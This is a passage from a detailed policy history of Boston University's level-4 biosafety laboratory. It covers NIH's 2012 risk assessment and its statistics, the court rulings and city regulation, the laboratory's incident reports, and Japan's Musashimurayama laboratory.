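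NIH held a public hearing in Roxbury in April 2012, where more than 50 people spoke over three hours, many of them fiercely against the laboratory. NIH published the final assessment in July, which came to 2,717 pages including the public's comments and NIH's answers.

### Thirteen pathogens and about 300 accidents

The method is easiest to follow in the reader's guide to the National Institutes of Health's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment for the Boston University National Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012). The analysts chose 13 pathogens, seven at biosafety level 3 and six at level 4, to represent the work planned for the building and the concerns of the public and the courts. They then sorted the pathogens by how easily they spread from person to person.

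| Spread between people | Level-3 agents | Level-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None, in the analysts' view | Anthrax, tularemia, Rift Valley fever | Tick-borne encephalitis |
| Probable, but at a low rate | Andes virus | Lassa, Junín and Nipah viruses |
| Enough evidence for a numerical model | Plague, SARS, 1918 influenza | Ebola (they treated Marburg as similar) |

Next they listed about 300 things that could go wrong, grouped them into roughly 30 kinds, and picked a few to represent the rest. They dropped hurricanes, for instance, because an earthquake would damage the building in a similar way and do more harm. The accidents they studied closely included a needlestick, a broken tube in a centrifuge, an earthquake, an aircraft crash and a road accident during a delivery.

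A worker's needlestick directly exposes only that worker. According to NIH, needlesticks or near misses typically happen at least once a year in these laboratories, and staff usually notice and report them, so doctors can isolate and treat the worker. The danger to the public comes from unreported needlesticks. The analysts expected one of these every 100 to 10,000 years. They assumed that it would always infect the worker, because they had no good data on the dose.

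A centrifuge spins samples at high speed to separate their contents, and if a tube breaks, a fine mist can escape when someone opens the lid. Air-supplied suits would protect the staff at level 4, but at level 3 the analysts expected one to four workers to inhale between zero and nine infectious units. An infectious unit is a single bacterium or virus particle, or a small clump. If a respirator failed at the same time, the dose could reach 900 units.

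Only the largest accidents could expose the public directly. Tetra Tech estimated that an earthquake would destroy the building and release every pathogen in it at once only once every 10,000 to 1 million years. The nearest passers-by, about 100 feet away beyond a fence, would on average inhale at most one unit of Rift Valley fever virus, and only a small fraction of a unit of any other agent. These doses are small because the laboratory would hold only small quantities of pathogens, which the open air would dilute.

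The analysts used dose-response curves to turn a dose into a chance of infection. In the simplest curve, each organism has the same chance r of starting an infection, and a person who receives d organisms on average becomes infected with probability 1 − exp(−rd). If d is 0.01 and r is 0.5, the probability is about 0.5 percent. An average dose below one organism therefore carries a small risk, whereas the sponsors' consultants had assumed in 2004 that it carried none. The method's weak point is its data, because nobody can ethically infect volunteers with these agents. The curves came instead from animal experiments and from a panel of experts who answered several rounds of questionnaires. According to Saris, the analysts used these curves to estimate that an earthquake would infect a member of the public with Rift Valley fever once in 100,000 years and with Ebola once in 6 million years.

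### From one infected worker to an outbreak

The larger risk to the city was secondary infection, in which somebody who had caught the disease in the laboratory or from a release passed it on. The University of Utah group estimated this risk for plague, SARS, 1918 influenza and Ebola with a branching model. The model begins with one infected worker, who infects a random number of other people. Each of them infects a random number in turn, until the chain dies out or grows into an epidemic. The group took the probabilities from real outbreaks, so its SARS figures come from cities such as Beijing, Singapore and Toronto.

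A model of this kind allows for chance, which a single average does not. Suppose each case infects two others on average, and the number varies only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. The probability q that a chain started by one person dies out then satisfies q = exp(2(q − 1)), which gives q of about 0.2. About one introduction in five would die out without any public health response. Most SARS patients infected nobody and a few infected many, so a SARS chain is more likely to die out early, but the chains that survive grow faster.

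Two lawyers have reported the results differently. In *Testimony of Seth Jaffe on Behalf of Boston University*, Jaffe told the Boston city council that plague had the highest frequency of secondary infection, once in 518 to 18,000 years, followed among the agents he listed by Ebola, at once in 550 to 16,000. Judge Saris attached the Ebola range to 1918 influenza and called it the highest. The NIH reader's guide fits Jaffe's version better, since it describes Ebola as behaving much like plague and gives influenza and SARS a range of 500 to 5,000 years. Both versions give similar chances of a secondary infection over the laboratory's planned life of 50 years, calculated with the formula P = 1 − exp(−t/T).

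| Event | Return period in years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary plague infection (Jaffe) | 518 to 18,000 | 9.2 to 0.3 percent |
| Secondary Ebola infection (Jaffe) | 550 to 16,000 | 8.7 to 0.3 percent |
| Secondary influenza or SARS infection (National Institutes of Health) | 500 to 5,000 | 9.5 to 1.0 percent |
| Plague outbreak of ten cases (National Institutes of Health) | 10,000 to 1 million | 0.5 to 0.005 percent |
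| 1918 influenza outbreak of more than 1,000 cases (National Institutes of Health) | 10,000 to 1 million | 0.5 to 0.005 percent |
| Member of the public infected with Rift Valley fever by an earthquake (Saris) | 100,000 | 0.05 percent |

NIH concluded that no secondary infection was likely with any of the pathogens during the laboratory's 50 years. That is true even at the upper estimate, a 9 percent chance. But a resident who reads that infections "might occur over 500-5,000 years of operation, far beyond the facility lifetime" would probably not guess that the chance could be that high.

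The broad categories that NIH used for frequencies make the risk even harder to judge. One category runs from once in 100 years to once in 10,000 years, or from a 39 percent chance over 50 years to a 0.5 percent chance. NIH placed an influenza outbreak of more than 100 cases in this category. A frequency of once in 100 years cannot be right, because such an outbreak must begin with a secondary infection, and NIH expected a secondary infection no more than once in 500 years.

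The two kinds of outbreak also call for different precautions. Plague may be as likely as influenza to infect one more person, but doctors can stop it with antibiotics and isolation, and NIH expected larger plague outbreaks to be very rare. Of the 13 agents, NIH thought only influenza could realistically cause an outbreak of more than 1,000 cases within a million years. The upper estimate of that chance is one in 200 over the laboratory's life. An influenza outbreak that had reached 1,000 people would be hard to contain within one city.

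### How cautious were the assumptions?

NIH said it had leaned towards overestimating the risk. Where the evidence gave a range, analysts used values from the higher end, and they assumed the earthquake would destroy every barrier at once. They also assumed that every unreported needlestick would infect the worker, though needlesticks often do not cause infection.

The assumption that a needlestick would go unnoticed is also much less cautious than NIH claimed. NIH wrote that the analysts had assumed this for the sake of argument, although trained staff would notice and report the accident. But the analysts also estimated that an unnoticed needlestick would happen only once in 100 to 10,000 years, which already assumes good reporting. If one needlestick happens each year, this estimate means that staff fail to report only between one in 100 and one in 10,000. That is optimistic, because staff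 may be embarrassed or afraid of losing their jobs.

In 2011 the NRC committee had questioned the draft's frequency for unreported needlesticks. It expected them to be more common, based on experience in real laboratories, and noted that the draft itself cited evidence of workers keeping quiet for fear of reprisal and stigma. It asked NIH to test whether other frequencies would change the result. The frequency in the final reader's guide is still once in 100 to 10,000 years.

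The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of unreported needlesticks, which the NRC committee did not trust. Suppose, as an illustration, that staff failed to report one needlestick in ten. Unreported needlesticks would then happen every ten years, ten times as often as the highest rate in NIH's range. If the average interval between secondary infections in the most pessimistic plague estimate shortened in proportion, from 518 years to about 52, the chance of a secondary infection over 50 years would rise from 9 percent to 62 percent. Nobody has shown that reporting is that bad among people who work with plague, and needlesticks do not always infect. Level-4 laboratories also had no known infections in about 700,000 working hours when NIH wrote, which is evidence against so high a figure. But infections had already gone unrecognised at Boston University, where three researchers caught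 tularemia in 2004, two in May and one in September, and nobody recognised the cause until that autumn.

The committee also said that NIH's analysts had underestimated how often protective equipment fails and how often people break procedure, and that their failure rate for powered respirators was unrealistic. It asked why they had not modelled someone carrying a contaminated object out of the laboratory, which had caused serious problems at real laboratories. It disputed the low frequency they gave for the great earthquake, since a magnitude 5.8 earthquake had struck Virginia only months before. It considered one probability, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷, absurdly precise for a calculation based on so many estimates. It also found about five definitions of R0, some of them wrong.

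Most of these points would raise the estimated risk, but the committee did not say they would raise it much. It was satisfied with the modelling of secondary infections and had no concerns about the transport analysis, which estimated that a delivery accident would infect a member of the public less than once in a million years. Jaffe told the council that NIH had addressed the committee's remaining comments by July 2012, and that both expert panels endorsed the assessment's conclusions. The second claim overstates the NRC committee's view, since it described the document as "closer to" being sound and disagreed with several of its frequencies.

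### City, suburb and countryside

To compare the sites, the modellers built an artificial population from each site's postal code and simulated an ordinary weekday in spring. In Boston the average person had 44.0 contacts of at least ten minutes, compared with 37.6 in Tyngsborough and 20.8 in Peterborough.

A gap of that size could matter a great deal for some agents. Under the simplifying assumption that R0 is proportional to contacts, an agent with an R0 of 1.5 in Boston would have one of about 1.3 in Tyngsborough and 0.7 in Peterborough, where it could not sustain an outbreak. The 2007 draft could not have detected this effect because the agents it considered spread too poorly.

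NIH nevertheless found only slightly higher risks in Boston. It explained that many people commute to and from the two smaller towns, so an infected worker at a rural laboratory would also pass the disease to people who live elsewhere. The analysts added that the uncertainty ranges for the three sites overlapped considerably, and called the differences minimal.

The argument from commuting is sensible, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the sites are equally risky. Most of the uncertainty is about how often a worker becomes infected without anyone knowing, and that frequency would be the same everywhere because NIH assumed an identical building and identical work at each site. If the frequency is uncertain by a factor of 100, the three sites' ranges will be wide and will overlap, even if an infected worker in Boston reliably causes twice as much harm as one in Peterborough.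 A fair comparison would assume that a worker is infected and compare the outbreaks that follow at each site. NIH estimated some of these differences and found them small for the public as a whole and somewhat larger for local residents.

The city also had advantages, including far more police, firefighters and medical staff, and an emergency operations centre. The NRC committee praised the ample isolation space at the hospital next door. A pathogen that escaped into the environment would have fewer wild animals to live in than in the country. But a plane crash was more likely in Boston because of the nearby airport.

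One NIH finding weakens the neighbours' position in particular. The analysts could not show that people close to Albany Street ran a greater risk from secondary infections than people farther away. A worker infected by a needlestick in the laboratory would first endanger family, friends and fellow passengers, who may live anywhere in the region. If the analysts are right, the danger from a contagious agent fell more on greater Boston as a whole than on Roxbury and the South End. The neighbours would still face the small risk from an earthquake. They might also suffer more if a disease reached them, since NIH acknowledged that poor and minority residents had worse health and less access to care.

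In January 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reaffirmed its funding for the laboratory in its current location. The formal notice, *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013), concluded that the laboratory posed minimal risk to the surrounding community.

### The residents return to court

The parties to the federal lawsuit of 2006 had been waiting for this assessment. In February 2013 the residents asked Judge Saris to stop federal money for both level-3 and level-4 research in the building until NIH had done a proper study. Their main arguments, set out in the Conservation Law Foundation's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013), were that the comparison of sites was an after-the-fact rationalisation favouring a building that already stood, and that NIH still justified the building with a 2002 view of the country's need for such laboratories.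 They also disputed the assumptions behind the risk estimates.

Some of the residents' objections were stronger than others. They pointed out that the university had sold the Tyngsborough property in 2008, so NIH had compared Boston with a site that was no longer available. As Saris observed, the comparison could still show something about suburban sites. The residents also objected that a laboratory on 210 or 700 acres need not have the same design as one on a city block. NIH replied that a different design would not change the chance of a needlestick, and the residents had no rebuttal.

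Critics had a better case on total risk. NIH had narrowed 300 possible accidents to a few examples and never added up their risks. The rates of independent accidents add together, so ten kinds of accident that each happen once in 5,000 years would together cause an accident every 500 years on average. NIH also set aside other ways a worker could become infected, including animal bites and spills. The agency replied that adding up selected scenarios would mislead the public, and that the needlestick and earthquake scenarios together reasonably approximated the total risk. Outsiders could not check that approximation without a published total.

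Other critics doubted that the city could cope with an accident. The Massachusetts Nursing Association argued that the nearby hospital lacked the capacity for an outbreak, and a city councillor said that police officers and firefighters had told him they were unprepared. The NRC committee disagreed with the nurses. The university had paid to train the emergency services, including a $200,000 grant to bring in outside instructors.

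### The ruling of 2013

Saris ruled for NIH on 30 September 2013 and refused to stop the funding. Under the National Environmental Policy Act she had to decide whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the consequences, while deferring to it on scientific questions. She found that NIH had done so, relying heavily on the two panels of outside experts who had criticised the work for years.

The residents' argument about public transport troubled her most. They said that an infected worker on the subway or a bus would meet far more strangers than one who drove to Tyngsborough or Peterborough, and NIH admitted that its calculations did not include this effect. She accepted the omission for three reasons. First, NIH had found no scientific studies that would let it calculate the effect, and the law does not require an agency to measure something when no one yet knows how. Second, NIH had discussed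 the problem in its text. Third, its influenza and SARS figures came partly from large cities with mass transit, so they already included some transmission on trains and buses.

The last reason is only a partial answer, because data from Beijing and Toronto can show how fast SARS spreads in a city with a subway but not how much slower it would spread from a town without one. To estimate that difference, the modellers counted only contacts of ten minutes or more, which leaves out many brief encounters on a platform or a crowded pavement. One of the experts on the Blue Ribbon Panel had advised against counting shorter contacts because the models were not reliable enough to compare them, and NIH's consultants thought that most transmission happens in longer ones. Saris called the missing data a shortcoming of the assessment and said that NIH could have explained in more detail why the existing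 research was inadequate.

Her other answer was that the danger on a crowded train came mainly from level-3 agents. In the 2012 assessment, all the highly transmissible airborne agents belonged to level 3. The level-4 agents, as far as scientists knew, needed direct contact with an infected person's body, so a crowded train would hardly affect their spread. Eleven level-3 laboratories already operated in the Boston area. She concluded that only the new building's level-4 work posed a unique risk, and that a greater danger from level-3 agents on public transport did not justify stopping the building.

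The scientific part of this argument is well supported. The NRC committee had made the same point in 2007, and NIH's estimates support it, since NIH's conclusions singled out influenza and SARS as possible sources of infection among the public. Jaffe concluded from the same evidence that a level-4 laboratory is almost certainly less dangerous to the public than a level-3 one. That is plausible for the agents in this assessment, although by his own figures Ebola was nearly as likely as plague to cause at least one secondary infection, and the large difference is in the size of the outbreak that might follow.

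The legal part is less convincing. The residents had also asked the court to stop the level-3 work, and a twelfth laboratory adds to the risk from the other eleven. Those eleven did not necessarily handle the agents that worried NIH's modellers. Many level-3 rooms are in hospitals, where staff work with tuberculosis. The 1918 influenza virus poses a different risk, and we cannot judge from the other level-3 laboratories whether a city centre is a good place to study it.

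Saris privately read the full study of terrorism and sabotage, which was secret and therefore unavailable to the residents. One of its scoring methods ranked Boston as the most attractive target of the three sites, because of its population and its closeness to other targets. The study rated insiders a bigger threat than outsiders, and concluded that with extra security measures the risk would be much the same at all three sites. Before she ruled, Saris ordered the defendants to report whether they had put those measures in place, and they gave evidence that they had done so or would before research began.

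She wrote that it might have been wiser to choose a place with fewer people, where "public fear and opposition" would be weaker, but that a court could not make that decision. She also conceded that NIH should ideally have taken its hard look before it paid for the building, though she saw no evidence that the result would have been different. She credited the residents who had lost with "an integral role" in making NIH consider the risks and the alternatives. The state had approved level-3 research in the building in March 2013, but the level-4 rooms were still not in use.

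## Boston since 2013: the proposed city ban and the laboratory's record

After losing before Judge Saris, opponents could still turn to the Boston City Council. Councillor Charles Yancey proposed an ordinance to ban level-4 research in the city, as Chuck Turner had ten years earlier. More than 300 people, including residents and university staff, attended the April 2014 hearing at City Hall, according to The Daily Free Press, a Boston University student newspaper.

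Yancey thought the city would gain little and risk a great deal. He told The Daily Free Press that a single mechanical failure could expose people without their knowing it, and that the army might have to enforce a quarantine. Boston University answered in *BU Questions Claims Behind Ordinance to Ban BSL-4 Research* that strict, independent regulation makes research safe and a ban unnecessary. Jaffe, the university's lawyer, warned the council that the ordinance would not survive in court. He said it had no rational basis because level-3 laboratories, which it did not ban, were probably more dangerous to the public.

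Jaffe was right that the ordinance missed the agents most likely to cause a large outbreak. According to the 2012 assessment, a pathogen was also more likely to escape through an infected worker than through the mechanical failure Yancey feared. But Jaffe's argument is an equally good reason to restrict level-3 work, and the university did not propose such a restriction. Residents could also reasonably fear an untreatable disease more than a contagious one that doctors can treat.

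The council rejected the ban by eight votes to five on 14 May 2014. On the same day a state judge, Janet Sanders, dismissed the residents' remaining challenge to the risk assessment. BU Today's *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation* quotes her as saying that the analysts had assumed in each scenario that "everything that could go wrong would go wrong". Her description was too generous, because their estimate for needlesticks assumed that staff would report nearly all of them.

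### The remaining approvals

The Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health department, approved level-3 research in the building in October 2013. It then asked the Boston Biosafety Committee, an advisory group of scientists and residents, to examine the level-4 application. The members reviewed 18 documents over eleven meetings and sent them back to the university for changes until they were satisfied, according to *NEIDL Biosafety Level 4 Permit Application* by Farland (2015), the commission's director of biological safety. In March 2015 they recommended approval on several conditions. The university had to show that it could isolate an exposed worker and give the City Council 30 days' notice of each new level-4 project. The members also wanted the city to hire a consultant with level-4 experience, which it did in 2016.

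Tito Jackson, who represented Roxbury on the city council, continued to oppose the laboratory. He proposed a moratorium on research with potentially pandemic viruses. *City Council Meeting Discusses Proposed Level 4 Research Moratorium* (Maniscalco, 2016) reports that about 25 spectators attended the hearing in August 2016. The CDC approved level-4 work that December, after more than two years of review. Kaeslin and Levene reported that Jackson, by then running for mayor, responded by proposing a complete ban again.

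Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Present Case for Next-Level Research* (2017) reports that Jackson was the only opponent among 19 speakers at the Biosafety Committee's public meeting in March 2017. He said that the neighbourhood already had methadone clinics and a highway, and that New England's largest bus depot was less than a mile from where the university meant "to bring Ebola in a UPS truck". His objection to transport was weak, because the NRC committee had accepted that part of the 2012 assessment without reservation. His complaint about the burden on the area was about fairness, so a risk estimate could not resolve it.

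The fall from 300 people to one opponent is weak evidence that opponents changed their minds. The university's news service reported the 2017 figure, and by then the opponents had lost in federal court, in state court and on the council. People who expect to lose may stay at home even if they still distrust the laboratory.

The city gave its approval in December 2017, and the first level-4 agents arrived in August 2018, almost ten years after construction ended. In *Permitting Process of Biosafety Level 4 Facility*, two city regulators, Muchohi and Farland (2018), attribute the delay partly to the lawsuits and proposed bans, but also to the need for two separate approvals, the renovation of the hospital's isolation unit and staff changes. Some of that time went into precautions that the neighbours needed, including emergency drills.

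### What the city can inspect and stop

The city's power over the laboratory comes from a regulation that the health commission's board passed on 19 September 2006, about seven weeks after Judge Gants ruled against the sponsors. The regulation does not mention the tularemia infections of 2004, and the planned laboratory was a reason for writing it. But several of the city's requirements, which Farland (2012) explained to laboratory staff in *Boston Municipal Requirements for Biocontainment Laboratories*, directly address the failures that Barry's investigators had found.

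| Failure in 2004 | What the city came to require |
|---|---|
| The university did not check that it had received the strain it ordered | A written procedure for verifying strains |
| Nobody connected the researchers' illnesses with their work | A medical check on any worker who is off sick for two days in a row |
| The city heard of the first illnesses more than five months late | A report of any significant exposure within one business day |
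| The university's biosafety committee could not make laboratories comply | City inspections, with fines and closure as penalties |

The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019) allows inspectors to enter a level-3 or level-4 laboratory with or without notice and read any document about its operation. The fine for a violation is $1,000 a day, which is little to a large university. More seriously, the commission's executive director can close a laboratory immediately, before any hearing, if a violation endangers the public. The city also forbids classified research on dangerous agents, which settles one of the peace groups' old complaints about secrecy.

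Residents have more influence in Boston than on Saskatoon's liaison committee, because the Biosafety Committee reviews each level-4 project before it can start. Five of its eleven members were community members in 2018. But the executive director appoints them and makes the final decision. Level-3 projects need only the director's approval, and the 2015 condition about notifying the City Council applies only to level 4. The city therefore gives residents the least say over the agents that the 2012 assessment found most likely to cause a large outbreak.

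From 1994 the city prohibited level-4 work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have combined in the laboratory. In August 2018 the Biosafety Committee supported a project of this kind involving Ebola and Marburg viruses. The committee proposed replacing the ban with a review of each project (Muchohi, McAdam and McCann, 2018, *Boston Biosafety Update*). The health commission amended its rules in January 2019, removing the city's only partial ban on level-4 work less than five years after the council had rejected a ban on all such work.

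### The record of exposures

Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Quarterly Reports*, which go back to 2012, list staff accidents and near misses. Eleven of these reports, from quarters between October 2018 and September 2025, contain 21 entries for the laboratory and no infections.

| Containment level | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 10 | Seven faults in suits or gloves, a cut finger, a bruised foot and a near miss with no description |
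| Level 3 | 3 | Two damaged coveralls and a cut hand |
| Level 2 or none given | 8 | A probable needlestick, two mouse bites, two splashes and three bruises or small cuts |

The suit and glove faults are the most informative entries. In March 2019 a technician who had been handling cells infected with Ebola and Marburg viruses took off the suit and noticed a wet glove. It had four pinholes, but the glove underneath was intact. According to Boston University's *BU Incident Report Summary For Q1 2019* (2019), safety staff blamed the way air hoses were connected and reminded researchers to be careful. Two years later another researcher got a pinhole in a suit glove while examining the body of a monkey infected with Ebola. Boston University's *NEIDL Agent Incident Reporting Summary January 2021* (2021) states that investigators found two intact gloves beneath it and again blamed the air connection.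 Suit gloves tore again in 2022, 2023 and 2025, though not necessarily for the same reason.

The extra gloves protected the level-4 workers, as intended. But the same small fault recurred after a reminder, and an infection would need only a few such faults at once. In 2011 the NRC committee said the analysts underestimated how often protective equipment fails. The reports show that it fails routinely, two or three times a year in these quarters, but they don't give the hours worked, so nobody can compare this rate with the one in the assessment.

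The record of sharp injuries fits NIH's prediction of at least one needlestick or near miss a year in such laboratories. These eleven quarters include a probable needlestick and two cuts at levels 3 and 4. The needlestick involved a level-2 bacterium. However, the 2012 estimate depended on how many needlesticks staff would fail to report, and a list of reported accidents cannot show that number. A small hint comes from February 2021, when safety staff retrained someone whose suit had torn to notify them immediately, which suggests that the notice had come late.

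The reports have also become less useful. The 2021 entries explain where the hole was, what the researcher had been doing and why the reviewers ruled out an exposure. In Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025), the whole description of a level-4 event in May is "Near miss incident determined to be non-exposure". The 2025 reports also no longer have a column for whether an illness followed. In July 2025 a mouse that had been given West Nile virus bit a doctoral student. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Q3 2025* (2025) shows that the university told the city, but not whether the student became ill. An infection would probably still have become known, since the university must report one to the city.

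### What seven years can show

If secondary infections had a return period of 500 years, the shortest that NIH gave, the laboratory would have a 98.6 percent chance, or exp(−7/500), of having none in its first seven years of level-4 work, which began in August 2018. If staff failed to report one needlestick in ten, as in the earlier illustration, the return period would be about 52 years and the chance of having none would still be 87 percent. The laboratory would very probably have a clean record in either case, although it would be about ten times as dangerous in the second.

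A clean record rules out very bad performance. If accidents happened once every T years on average, the chance of t years without one would be below 5 percent only if T were less than about t/3. Seven clean years are therefore good evidence against an accident every two years and almost no evidence about one every 50 years. Showing from experience alone that accidents happen less than once every 500 years would take about 1,500 years of clean operation.

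The same arithmetic applies to the nearly 700,000 hours worked in level-4 laboratories without an infection. NIH wrote that it could not put a number on the risk to workers because there were no infections to count. It could have given an upper limit of about one infection in 233,000 hours. If 40 people each spent 600 hours a year in a level-4 laboratory, a rate at that limit would mean one infected worker about every ten years. The real rate may be far lower, but an infection-free record of this length is not enough to prove it.

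### The dispute of October 2022

In October 2022 researchers at the laboratory posted a draft paper about experiments they had done at biosafety level 3 on a modified coronavirus, and alarming newspaper stories followed within days. Much of the argument was about whether the experiments should have been done at all, but the facts relevant to oversight are who knew about them and who should have known.

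The university said that its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the work. The commission confirmed its approval and said it would check whether the researchers had kept to the proposal. NIAID, whose grants the paper acknowledged, had not known about the experiments. One of its officials told the news site STAT that the researchers had not specified them in their grant applications or made them clear in their progress reports. The university replied that it did not have to notify NIAID because it had paid for the experiments itself, NIAID's money had only helped to develop tools, and the work had not made the virus more dangerous than the original strain.

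Federal rules at the time required a special review before the health department funded research expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. Because the rules were tied to funding, a university could reasonably argue that they did not cover work it paid for itself, even if federally funded tools had made that work possible. NIH said it would look into whether the experiments should have gone through the review. Neither inquiry seems to have produced a public finding against the university.

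The city knew about the work when the funder did not, which supports the council's decision in 2014 to rely on local regulation. The weakness was that the city did not have to inform the council or consult the Biosafety Committee on a level-3 project. The city's ban on making dangerous agents more harmful applies only to work with no peaceful purpose, so academic research would rarely fall under it. Neighbours had learned of the tularemia cases from a late announcement, and they probably heard about these experiments from the news.

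### Federal money and new federal rules

There is little record of organised opposition in Boston since 2017. The Boston Public Health Commission is still looking for residents to serve on the Biosafety Committee, which takes about five hours a month. According to its *Biological Safety*, the commission is seeking volunteers from anywhere in the city but prefers those from the South End, Fenway and Chinatown. Roxbury, where the campaign against the laboratory began, is not among the preferred areas.

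Politicians now support the laboratory openly. In November 2026 NIAID awarded it $57.5 million over five years, and Senator Ed Markey said that its scientists "are keeping all of us safer from future pandemics". According to The Brink's *NIH Awards $57.5 Million to Boston University’s National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories* (2026), the money will pay for running the building, including its security systems, safety programmes, maintenance and training. Part of the laboratory's safety budget therefore depends on NIAID renewing its support. University researchers have also joined an effort to develop a vaccine against the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which has killed nearly 5,000 people in an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The laboratory's sponsors promised this kind of benefit in 2003.

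NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, contains a draft policy that would replace the agency's nearly 50-year-old guidelines on recombinant DNA. The policy would extend the duties of institutions' biosafety committees from genetic engineering to research on unmodified pathogens that cause human disease. It would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not fund. The public could comment until 19 October, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

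In a table of the main changes, NIH (2026) compares the draft with the present rules:

- **Approval of the institution.** A senior official would have to give NIH a written assurance that the institution complies. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years.
- **Review of experiments.** One committee member, or a few, could approve some lower-risk work on behalf of the whole committee. At present the full committee must do it.
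- **Lower containment.** NIH would decide the first request to handle an agent from the two highest risk groups at a lower level of containment. Committees could then approve later requests themselves for the agents that NIH had cleared.
- **Incidents.** Institutions would have to tell NIH about any incident at level 3 or 4, and post all their incident reports online, including minor ones that do not go to NIH.

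The incident rule would help residents of other cities most, because they may currently have to file a freedom of information request to see what Boston University already publishes. Compulsory templates might also stop entries from being cut to a single line. Since June 2025, institutions have had to post the minutes of their biosafety committees (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

The lighter review of low-risk work deserves more caution, because a system that gives the lowest class the least scrutiny can fail when the risk is misclassified. In 2004 the tularemia researchers were working at level 2 with a strain they believed to be harmless. The main changes would not have settled the 2022 dispute either. The university's biosafety committee had already reviewed those experiments, and NIH's table lists no new requirement to tell the funder about such work in advance.

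## Musashimurayama and Nagasaki: two level-4 laboratories in Japanese cities

Japan finished its first level-4 laboratory in 1981, but no level-4 virus entered it until 2019. The laboratory is in Musashimurayama, a city of about 70,000 people in the western suburbs of Tokyo, and belongs to the National Institute of Infectious Diseases (NIID), now part of the Japan Institute for Health Security (JIHS). Residents worked through their city council and mayor, and they delayed level-4 work for far longer than opponents in Boston, who relied mainly on the courts.

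### Why the laboratory stayed at level 3

In December 1981 the city council adopted a petition to stop the experiments before they began. The mayor then asked the health minister to delay them until citizens agreed that the laboratory was safe. In December 2020 a panel of Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare accepted that the ministry had not explained the project well enough to the city. This admission is better evidence of poor consultation than a complaint from residents would be, because the ministry had little to gain from it. Neighbours in Boston had also learned of the plan for their laboratory by chance.

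Residents also objected to the location because they feared exposure in a neighbourhood with schools and community buildings, according to SCMP's *Tokyo laboratory to handle world's deadliest viruses including Ebola*. The schools were close to the laboratory, which now has a liaison council. A membership list that Nagasaki University reproduced in 2016 includes the heads of a primary school and a special-needs school, as well as four leaders of neighbourhood associations.

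If the 2012 Boston assessment is right, a school next door adds less danger than people might expect, because an infected worker's first contacts may live far away. Nearby schools matter more in a fire or an evacuation, and the city later negotiated hard over both.

While the dispute lasted, the institute used the building for level-3 research and kept its level-4 systems in working order, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare.

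### The agreement of 2015

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 gave the government a reason to try again. The ministry pointed out that Japan was the only G7 country that could not use a level-4 laboratory. The Japan Medical Association, the country's main doctors' organisation, called for level-4 laboratories to start operating soon in its *BSL4施設の早期稼働を求める声明* (2015). It warned that Japanese research could fall behind and told the government to win residents over with thorough explanations.

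Health Minister Yasuhisa Shiozaki met the mayor, Masaru Fujino, in November 2014 and agreed to hold talks. Officials then held five meetings of the new liaison council, three public seminars and four tours of the building. The ministry counted 96 people at the seminars and 84 on the tours, together at most about one in 400 residents.

The minister and the mayor met again on 3 August 2015. Musashimurayama City's summary of the meeting, *厚生労働大臣との会談要旨*, lists the city's four demands and the minister's answers.

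| The city's demand | The minister's answer | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Put residents' safety first and improve disaster and evacuation planning | Agreed, and promised a system for informing neighbours | Staff hold fire, security and evacuation drills, and the ministry inspects twice a year |
| Restrict the work to diagnosis and treatment that patients' lives depend on | Agreed, adding that Japan had no Ebola or similar virus, so staff would only do testing for the time being | NIID imported five live viruses in 2019, but research remains off limits in principle |
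| Keep the liaison council and tours going, and have outside experts check the laboratory | Agreed | The council's 30th meeting was due in January 2026 |
| Study a move to a suitable place outside the city and reach a conclusion | Agreed | A panel set out criteria in 2020, but the ministry had still not chosen a site in December 2025 |

The mayor called the opening unavoidable on these terms, which was much weaker than an endorsement. On 7 August the minister formally designated the building as a site allowed to hold the most dangerous class of pathogens. The infectious disease law gave the minister that decision, so the city had negotiated without a legal veto.

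### Live viruses, and a promise to move

The mayor had accepted the laboratory partly because the viruses were not in Japan, but four years later the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare wanted to import them. In its briefing on the import, *感染症検査体制の強化に向けたエボラ出血熱等の一種病原体の輸入について*, officials explained that doctors need live virus to test whether a patient's antibodies can neutralise it, and so whether the patient is recovering. They also expected more accurate tests and better-trained staff. The 2020 Tokyo Olympics added urgency because it would bring many visitors from abroad.

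Officials held 13 briefings and tours between December 2018 and May 2019, then met the mayor again. According to Musashimurayama City's summary of that second negotiation, *厚生労働大臣との会談要旨* (2019), the health minister said that local understanding had improved but conceded that some people were still uneasy. In return for the import, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare made five promises, listed in its *厚生労働大臣 確認事項* (2019). These included stopping all work at once after an accident and involving city staff in planning the move. The Ebola, Marburg, Lassa, Crimean-Congo and South American haemorrhagic fever viruses arrived in September 2019.

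The 2015 understanding lasted four years. The government consulted the city before changing the terms, as it had promised, but it is hard to see how the mayor could have refused with the Olympics a year away.

The limit on research is now the most contested term. JIHS (2026) reports that the laboratory is the only one in Japan that can confirm suspected cases of diseases such as Ebola, and that it keeps to the ban. But it also plans to test antiviral drugs and vaccines in cells and animals, so that regulators could approve them quickly in an emergency, and this could be seen as either treatment or research. In December 2025 the mayor repeated the demand that the laboratory be limited to diagnosis and treatment. In the letter, Musashimurayama City's *国立健康危機管理研究機構国立感染症研究所村山支所の運営等に関する要望書* (2025), the mayor presents work towards new treatments as also needing residents' understanding.

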